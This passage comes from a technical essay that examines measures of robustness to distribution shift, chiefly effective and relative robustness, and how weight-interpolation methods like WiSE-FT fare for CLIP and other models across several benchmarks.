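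Adding images that every model gets right raises all the scores in the same way, so it barely changes the correlation. In the X-ray result, a smaller number of images may therefore produce the whole reversal, so the result doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of the patients. Correlation also doesn't measure slope, so a value of −0.99 could describe a loss of one point or thirty.

It is also hard to tell what the selected images have in common. Among the X-rays, one category of lung-lining abnormality was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). In Terra Incognita, the selected bobcats were more often half hidden or photographed in infrared. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to generate descriptions automatically for other datasets, but the results were unreliable. In one version of their abstract, they call the overall line "often" an artefact of pooling. The evidence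 supports the more cautious conference version, in which they write that it "can be" one.

### What does ρ mean without a rising line?

If reference and shifted accuracy are unrelated, the regression still gives a line and a value for ρ, but that value no longer has its usual meaning. Suppose the line fitted to Camelyon17 predicts 72.5% shifted accuracy for models at 95% reference accuracy, halfway between the extremes that Miller and colleagues observed. The best of these models then has ρ = +22.5 and the worst has ρ = −22.5, although nobody applied a robustness method to either. A high ρ for an interpolated model would therefore be within the range of ordinary training runs.

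If the line slopes downward, ρ is well defined but misleading. Suppose a baseline predicts 70% accuracy under the shift for models with 80% reference accuracy, and 60% for models with 90%. A model that scores 90% on the reference and 62% under the shift has ρ = +2. One that scores 80% and 69% has ρ = −1, even though it is seven points better under the shift. The first model has a positive ρ because it relies on a shortcut slightly less than other models with the same reference accuracy, and ρ leaves out most of the harm from that shortcut because the baseline already includes it.

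This also weakens one of the safer arguments for interpolation. Compared with fine-tuning, ALIGN at α = 0.5 loses 1.9 points of reference accuracy and gains 3.4 points under the shifts, so its ρ must rise if the baseline slopes upward. If the baseline fell by more than 1.8 points for each point of reference accuracy, ρ would fall. The ImageNet trends show no sign of such a slope.

When a test set pools groups with opposite trends, ρ averages over them. Suppose three quarters of the shifted images are type 1 and one quarter are type 2. As reference accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, ordinary models improve from 60% to 72% on type 1 but decline from 50% to 40% on type 2. Their overall shifted accuracy rises from 57.5% to 64%, so the pooled data show the usual upward trend. The next table compares three models with 80% reference accuracy.

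| Model | Type 1 | Type 2 | All shifted images | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 40% | 64% | 0 |
| Y | 70% | 50% | 65% | +1 |
| Z | 74% | 38% | 65% | +1 |

Y avoids the failure on type 2 but does slightly worse elsewhere. Z has a worse form of the same failure, but does well enough on type 1 that its pooled ρ is identical to Y's. To tell them apart, we would have to compute ρ separately for each type, which requires knowing each image's type.

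### When does a shift reveal that a model learned the wrong thing?

A model may learn a proxy, a feature that usually goes with the right answer, instead of the intended task. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, most pictures of cows show grass and most pictures of camels show sand, so a model could learn to recognise pasture instead of cows. A photograph of a cow on a beach would expose this, but new photographs of cows in other pastures would not, even if the light, the camera and the breed all changed.

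If a classifier of coloured digits looks only at colour, its accuracy equals the share of images whose colour matches the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tested standard methods on data where that share was 90%, 80% and 10%, and they scored well on the first two and poorly on the third. Adding a group of images in which colour still mostly matched the label left a large gap between worst-case and typical accuracy, but adding a group in which colour mostly didn't match made the gap much smaller.

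Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a shifted test set can show whether a model relies on a proxy only if the link between proxy and label changes enough to do real harm. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the condition as a reversal or sufficient weakening of that link. Under these conditions, models that gain reference accuracy through the proxy lose shifted accuracy, so there should be no strong upward trend. Most popular benchmarks do have one, which suggests that they are poor tests for this kind of failure.

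If this is right, the tight upward line that effective robustness (ρ) needs is also a sign that the shift as a whole doesn't penalize reliance on a proxy. The test sets on which ρ is best defined may therefore be the least useful for detecting such reliance.

A missing trend line doesn't prove that a test set exposes a proxy, since Camelyon17 shows that differences between training runs can also remove the line. The OODSelect results suggest that some benchmarks with a strong line also contain images that penalise a shortcut, but pooling those images with the rest hides their effect.

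A proxy can also go unnoticed when all the baseline models rely on it to a similar degree. A shift that breaks the proxy then lowers the whole trend line and leaves ρ near zero for each model. ObjectNet controls background and viewpoint so that models can't depend on the usual ones, and accuracy drops a lot, yet ordinary models still follow a fairly good line. The shared failure appears as the distance between the trend line and the line of equal accuracy on both test sets. Since ρ measures only the distance from the trend line, a report of ρ without the accuracies would omit this failure.

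A user who cares only about average accuracy can reasonably object that a correlation isn't spurious if it keeps helping on average under a shift. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the average can hide harm to particular groups, such as patients with certain conditions, for whom the model with higher average accuracy is the worse choice.

None of these studies tested interpolated models on the images where the trend reverses. The closest evidence comes from zero-shot vision-language models, before any fine-tuning or interpolation. On the OODSelect subsets, these models show a clearly positive correlation between reference and shifted accuracy, from 0.62 on VLCS to nearly 1 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the models were not trained specifically on either test set, or may have seen both on the web.

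Fine-tuning could plausibly teach a model a shortcut that the zero-shot model lacks, and averaging the two models' weights might then weaken it. But the averaged model could also keep the shortcut and gain accuracy only on the other images, as model Z does. Salaudeen and colleagues have released the selected subsets, so a researcher could test which happens by fine-tuning a CLIP model on one of the training sets, varying α, and measuring accuracy separately on the selected images and the rest.

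## Do interpolation gains hold up under other measures?

When fine-tuning on ImageNet damages CLIP, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones repairs much of the damage, whichever measure we use. The results are less consistent for other starting models, smaller fine-tuning sets and tasks that CLIP can't already do. In a few cases, the interpolated model is worse than both models it came from.

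### What does each measure assume?

An alternative to ρ is to compare models' accuracies on shifted data when their reference accuracies match, which can be done even for datasets without a trend line. This comparison relies on equal reference accuracy meaning equal skill at the task, which may not hold if the models differ on particular classes or on web images.

Another way to measure the gains is to plot accuracy on the reference test set against accuracy on the shifted one for every α from 0 to 1. If the curve passes above and to the right of another model's point, some interpolated model beats that model on both test sets. This comparison assumes that the user can find the right α without labelled examples of the shift. It is also unfair to compare a whole family of models with a single point, unless the competing method gets its own range of settings, such as different learning rates.

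Relative robustness, τ, is the change in accuracy under distribution shift relative to a baseline model. It measures the effect of averaging alone if the baseline is the fine-tuned model, and the combined effect of fine-tuning and averaging if the baseline is the pretrained model. With the pretrained baseline, leaving the model unchanged gives τ = 0, so a method can score well while barely changing the model. A pretrained model with high accuracy under shift also has more accuracy to lose.

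### ImageNet-RIB: change from the pretrained model

Hwang and colleagues built their ImageNet-RIB benchmark around that second version of τ, and expanded the work in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. The benchmark uses eight test sets: the five natural shifts from the WiSE-FT experiments, cartoon and drawing versions of ImageNet's validation images, and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to those images. They fine-tune a model on one set, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for each set.

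Let A_pre(j) be the pretrained model's accuracy on set j, and A_i(j) its accuracy there after fine-tuning on set i. The robustness improvement for set i is

RI_i = (1/7) · Σ_{j≠i} [A_i(j) − A_pre(j)]

and the mean robustness improvement, mRI, is the average of RI_i over the eight sets. An mRI of −5 means that fine-tuning on one set costs five points on the others, on average.

In the main experiments, every model had already been trained on ImageNet, so the starting weights θ0 are not those of a zero-shot model, unlike in the original WiSE-FT experiments. The table gives mRI for one architecture, ViT-B/16, with α = 0.5. AugReg is a recipe of augmentation and regularisation, and linear probing trains only the final layer.

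| Pretraining data | Fine-tuned | Linear probing | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AugReg | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-21k | −0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | −5.5 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | −38.0 | −2.0 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −2.0 | −21.6 |

WiSE-FT ranked first or second among the methods tested, sometimes tied, for all 11 models without web pretraining, and its mRI was always positive. The method that came closest to it also averaged weights, combining the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and two others trained with penalties against forgetting.

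For the two web-pretrained models in the table, WiSE-FT ranked sixth of nine. Its mRI was 16 to 20 points higher than plain fine-tuning's, but the model was still far worse than before fine-tuning. A coin flip between the pretrained and fine-tuned models would give half the fine-tuned model's mRI. For LAION-2B that is −19.1, and the interpolated model scores 2.5 points lower. In the main WiSE-FT experiment, interpolation easily beat the coin flip.

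mRI depends heavily on the choice of α. Hwang and colleagues define α as the share of the pretrained weights, so their best value of 0.9 is α = 0.1 in the usual notation. It raises mRI from −18.1 to −1.6 for the OpenAI model and from −21.6 to −2.4 for the LAION-2B model. They chose this value using the test results, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison with other methods unfair. It was also the smallest share of fine-tuned weights they tried. Using only the pretrained weights would give an mRI of zero, so these models score better on this measure without fine-tuning.

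mRI is limited because it ignores how well the model learned its new task. When the ImageNet AugReg model was trained on ImageNet-A, it reached 97.5% accuracy on the training images with plain fine-tuning but only 56.6% with WiSE-FT. Much of the 97.5% may be memorisation, but mRI can't distinguish a model that avoided memorising from one that learned too little.

### How much of the collapse comes from the optimiser?

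The LAION-2B and OpenAI results also depend on an unusual choice of training settings. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, which is standard for ImageNet classifiers. The WiSE-FT experiments on CLIP used AdamW, which scales each weight's updates separately, with a much smaller learning rate. When Hwang and colleagues switched to AdamW at 10⁻⁵, the plainly fine-tuned LAION-2B model had an mRI of −4.8 instead of −38.1 and still fitted 99.7% of its training images.

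Changing the optimiser therefore recovered 33 points, twice as much as interpolation did. The results for this setting cover only plain fine-tuning, so we don't know how much interpolation would add. The web-pretrained models still had the lowest mRI of the four ViT-B/16 models retested this way, which supports the claim that they lose more in fine-tuning. But the size of that loss, and of any gain from undoing it, reflects the training run as much as interpolation.

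Small fine-tuning sets seem to worsen the loss of accuracy. Most sets in the benchmark have 50,000 images or fewer, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million, and a LAION-2B CLIP model lost more accuracy when it trained on smaller subsets of ImageNet. But the AdamW results show that small datasets don't always lead to a collapse.

Interpolation can also do harm. In a separate experiment that started from zero-shot CLIP models, plain fine-tuning gave OpenAI's ResNet-50 an mRI of −24.1, and WiSE-FT lowered it to −29.1. The interpolated model was therefore less accurate on the other sets than both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model. The same happened, by smaller margins, with two ResNet-50 CLIP models pretrained on 12 and 15 million images. The architecture can't fully explain this, because interpolation raised the mRI of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels from −5.2 to 1.2. The usual assumption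 that accuracy stays high along the line between the two sets of weights evidently needs checking for each model.

The eight sets also aren't fully independent. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap, and the cartoon, drawing and corruption sets all alter the same validation photographs. A model fine-tuned on the cartoons has been trained on the correct labels for the photographs underlying ImageNet-C, so some of its improvement there may come from recognising those photographs.

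### The ranking under ρ

The benchmark also allows a direct comparison between mRI and ρ. Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a held-out part of each fine-tuning set as the reference test set, then calculated mean ρ on the other sets. For the two ImageNet-based models in this comparison, WiSE-FT fell from second place by mRI to fourth by ρ. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones, came first.

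LoRA barely fitted the fine-tuning sets in the main experiments, which is probably why it scored well on ρ, since low reference accuracy lowers the predicted shifted accuracy. For the ImageNet AugReg model, LoRA's mean ρ was −3.7 and WiSE-FT's was −11.6, but LoRA's mRI was only 2.6, compared with 4.5 for WiSE-FT. ρ therefore ranked WiSE-FT lower even though it was more accurate under shift.

### What happens with few labelled images?

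ImageNet-RIB varies the fine-tuning set, whereas Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, varied the number of labelled images, from one per class on ImageNet up to the full dataset. They used ImageNet, iWildCam's animal photographs and Camelyon's tissue images. Following Taori and colleagues, they counted a method as successful only if both ρ and τ were positive.

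They measured τ from MSN, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet images without labels, even when the method started from CLIP. So τ for an interpolated CLIP model includes the difference between CLIP and MSN as well as the effect of interpolation. With one labelled image per class, interpolated CLIP had ρ = 29.9 and τ = 39.2 on the ImageNet shifts, while zero-shot CLIP, which used none of the labelled images, had ρ = 30.3 and τ = 38.7. Interpolation therefore improved shifted accuracy by half a point over the zero-shot model, and the rest of τ came from CLIP's pretraining. The improvement was one point with about 13 images per class and 5.6 points with all of ImageNet.

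On iWildCam, only WiSE-FT with CLIP had positive ρ and τ at every amount of training data, with ρ = 4.0 and τ = 4.8 on the full training set. Measuring τ relative to DINO instead, a network pretrained without labels, reduces it to 1.8, although the interpolated model and its ρ are unchanged. Interpolation failed when the starting model was MSN. MSN has no zero-shot classifier, so Singh and colleagues averaged the weights of a model with only its final layer trained and those of a fully fine-tuned one. On the full iWildCam data, the averaged model was 5.7 points less accurate under shift than the fine-tuned model.

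WiSE-FT's apparently most impressive result, on Camelyon, came from a fine-tuned model with no interpolation. Singh and colleagues report that only WiSE-FT with CLIP improved robustness there at every amount of data. However, they chose α from 0, 0.5 and 1 by reference accuracy and selected α = 1, which leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged.

| CLIP on the full Camelyon data | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | ρ |
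|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, α = 0 | 50.5% | 51.6% | −14.6 |
| Interpolated, α = 0.5 | 75.7% | 70.6% | −3.2 |
| Fine-tuned, α = 1 | 99.5% | 94.3% | +2.9 |

The middle value of ρ comes from putting the model's accuracies into the baseline that Singh and colleagues published. At α = 0.5, the interpolated model is nearly 24 points worse under shift than the fine-tuned model. It is also slightly worse than choosing at random between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' predictions, which would score 72.9%. The zero-shot model is close to chance on Camelyon, a two-class task, so it has almost no useful information for interpolation to restore. Poor zero-shot accuracy didn't prevent gains on satellite and wildlife images in the original experiments, but Camelyon shows that interpolation can fail badly when zero-shot accuracy is near chance.

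The Camelyon baseline is also weak, with an R² of 0.50. Singh and colleagues recommend prioritizing τ in such cases because it doesn't depend on the baseline. One of their tables lists a negative τ for the CLIP model with the smallest Camelyon training set, but the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper, 88.9% for CLIP and 79.1% for MSN, imply a value of nearly +10. Two rows of the table seem to be swapped.

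The comparison between WiSE-FT and other ways of fine-tuning CLIP doesn't isolate the effect of averaging weights. WiSE-FT started with CLIP's caption-based classifier as its final layer, while the main alternative had to learn a new final layer from the labelled images, which is a severe handicap with only one image per class.

### Which properties go with higher shifted accuracy?

If reference accuracy poorly predicts an interpolated model's accuracy under distribution shift, some other property might predict it better. In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such a property in 33 interpolated versions of three CLIP models.

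They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), and the phases carry most of the information about edges and shapes. They took pairs of ImageNet images and shifted the phases of one towards those of the other in 100 steps, then did the same with the amplitudes. At each step they recorded the model's class probabilities. They measured sensitivity as the share of rapid fluctuations in those probabilities along the path.

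The table shows each predictor's R² for accuracy under distribution shift. The comparison group has 33 other ImageNet models, five of them from a leaderboard for robustness to corruptions.

| Predictor and models | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy, interpolated CLIP | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Phase sensitivity, interpolated CLIP | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
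| Phase sensitivity, other models | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

Among the CLIP models, those with lower sensitivity had higher shifted accuracy, and the fit was very good on every shifted dataset except ImageNetV2. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that CLIP models are more robust because changes that leave an image's meaning intact affect them less, but they describe the evidence as correlational.

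I think the R² values make the explanation look stronger than it is. The 33 models come from only three pairs of parents, so many of them are close neighbours on the same curve. Any property that changes smoothly with α and differs between the three architectures in the right order could fit well. Among the other models, the relation reverses, and those with higher phase sensitivity tended to do better under shift. So sensitivity to phase may describe what changes as we interpolate CLIP, but it can't replace ρ as a general measure of robustness. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no single property predicts shifted accuracy best across models and shifts.

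### What do newer fine-tuning papers report?

Newer fine-tuning papers compare their own methods with weight averaging. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAE-FT, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites another network's output as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which match a recognisable concept, such as a ladder. SAE-FT trains the autoencoder on zero-shot CLIP. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes that the dictionary can't express, and the activation of features that were inactive for the same image in the zero-shot model.

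Their main comparison uses accuracy, not ρ. It covers CLIP ViT-B/16 and four shifts, without ObjectNet.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Mean of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 49.1% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 53.9% | 52.2% | 64.4% |
| Simple penalty | 82.8% | 73.9% | 78.6% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 64.5% |
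| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 73.9% | 78.5% | 53.4% | 52.6% | 64.6% |

SAE-FT leads WiSE-FT by 1.2 points on ImageNet and 0.2 points under distribution shift, though WiSE-FT is still ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The simple penalty, which discourages any change in the image network's output, does almost as well as SAE-FT. Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's advantage over such direct penalties marginal.

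SAE-FT is more accurate than WiSE-FT on ImageNet and, by 0.2 points, on average under shift. Its ρ is nevertheless lower if the baseline rises by more than a sixth of a point for each point of ImageNet accuracy. Comparing the two methods at the same ImageNet accuracy would probably favour SAE-FT. At 82.9% on ImageNet, it is still more accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, while the WiSE-FT version in *The Geometry of Robustness*, at 82.5%, was not.

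The table also understates what interpolation gained over fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues took the WiSE-FT row from its original paper and the fine-tuned row from a later one. The fine-tuned model in the original paper averaged 53.8% over five shifts. If the table's fine-tuned row described that model, its ObjectNet accuracy would have to be about 32%, some 20 points below zero-shot CLIP. The row therefore almost certainly describes a different run, although both runs reached 81.3% on ImageNet.

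Mixed sources may also explain an odd result on iWildCam. WiSE-FT has a shifted F1 score of 30.8 at α = 0.5 and 33.1 at its "optimal" α of 0.8. Both are below the fine-tuned model's 35.6, and WiSE-FT's reference scores are lower too. Because the fine-tuned model is WiSE-FT at α = 1, α = 0.8 could hardly be optimal if both rows came from one run. The satellite images in FMoW allow a better comparison, because WiSE-FT with a tuned α and SAE-FT both have 69.2% reference accuracy. In the worst-performing region, SAE-FT scores 42.8% and WiSE-FT 42.1%. This 0.7-point difference is barely larger than SAE-FT's standard deviation of 0.5 over three runs, and the simple penalty also scores 42.8%.

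Morelli and colleagues also measured how closely each model's image representations resemble those of zero-shot CLIP, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. Fine-tuning reduced the similarity to 0.40 and interpolation (WiSE-FT) restored it to 0.83, while the simple penalty kept it at 1.00. Yet interpolation and the simple penalty have almost the same mean accuracy under shift. A model can therefore move well away from its pretrained representations without losing accuracy on these test sets, so closeness to the pretrained model is a poor proxy for that accuracy.

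### Language models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the ideas behind effective robustness to text, evaluating more than 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets. In many cases, performance on the reference data alone determined performance under shift. Models used zero-shot, or with a few examples in the prompt, were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, similar to the pattern in CLIP. Training methods meant to improve robustness did not significantly improve it.

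These results show that a trend line can be useful outside image classification, but not that models above the line understand questions better, because the shifted sets may reward the same shortcuts as the reference set. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared scores on shifted question-answering datasets with direct measurements of models' reliance on known shortcuts. Some datasets revealed this reliance much better than others, and some revealed it less well than an ordinary reference test. A high ρ on one of the latter would be little evidence that a model had avoided the shortcuts.

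Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) used a different measure in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They interpolated between an early and a late checkpoint of the same fine-tuning run, so θ0 had already begun to learn the task. Their measure, Pass@K, is the share of problems for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, then

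Pass@K = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose one model solves each problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but with four attempts the first reaches 94% and the second stays at 50%. Fine-tuning tends to push models towards the second pattern. Dang and colleagues found that Pass@1 rose during training while Pass@K fell for larger K, and that weight interpolation recovered nearly all of the lost Pass@K while improving Pass@1.

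Pass@K gains from interpolation are good evidence that it can preserve variety in a model's answers. They aren't evidence of robustness to distribution shift, because Pass@K can rise on the ordinary test set, where the kind of problem hasn't changed. Testing robustness would require comparing the same checkpoints on problems from a different source.

### What should a paper report?

A reader can check a claimed gain against another baseline only if the paper reports the accuracies it was calculated from. The following example uses the original WiSE-FT results for CLIP ViT-B/16.

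- The fine-tuned model is the one whose weights went into the average. Its learning rate was 3·10⁻⁵, with all the weights of the image network trained on ImageNet.
- One interpolated model uses the default α = 0.5. The other uses α = 0.45, which brings its reference accuracy closest to the fine-tuned model's.
- Baseline 1 is β(x) = expit(0.825·logit(x) − 1.609), which Singh and colleagues fitted to eight networks pretrained on ImageNet without labels and then trained on varying amounts of labelled data. It has an R² of 0.94 and a mean error of 1.75 points.
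- Baseline 2 is β(x) = expit(1.194·logit(x) − 0.493), the earlier line through five zero-shot models, which serves here only as a severe test.

| Model | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifts | ρ, baseline 1 | ρ, baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 58.1% | +30.7 | −2.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 53.8% | +13.6 | −24.1 |
| Interpolated, α = 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% | +22.3 | −15.5 |
| Interpolated, α = 0.45 | 81.2% | 63.3% | +23.2 | −14.5 |

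The ρ of the interpolated model at α = 0.5 changes by almost 38 points between the baselines, but its lead over the fine-tuned model is 8.7 points on both. A reader can try a third baseline by using it to predict shifted accuracy from the models' reference accuracies (81.7% interpolated, 81.3% fine-tuned), then subtracting the predictions from their measured shifted accuracies (63.0% and 53.8%). Quoting ρ alone can mislead, since the fine-tuned model has a ρ of +13.6 on baseline 1 even though fine-tuning lowered its shifted accuracy by 4.3 points.

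A full report would replace the column of means with a column for each shifted set. It would also give the standard deviation over several fine-tuning runs and identify the data used to choose α.

The specimen still doesn't allow a check against the two-test-set baseline. A paper on a model with public pretraining data could allow one by adding a column for accuracy on images like those used in pretraining.
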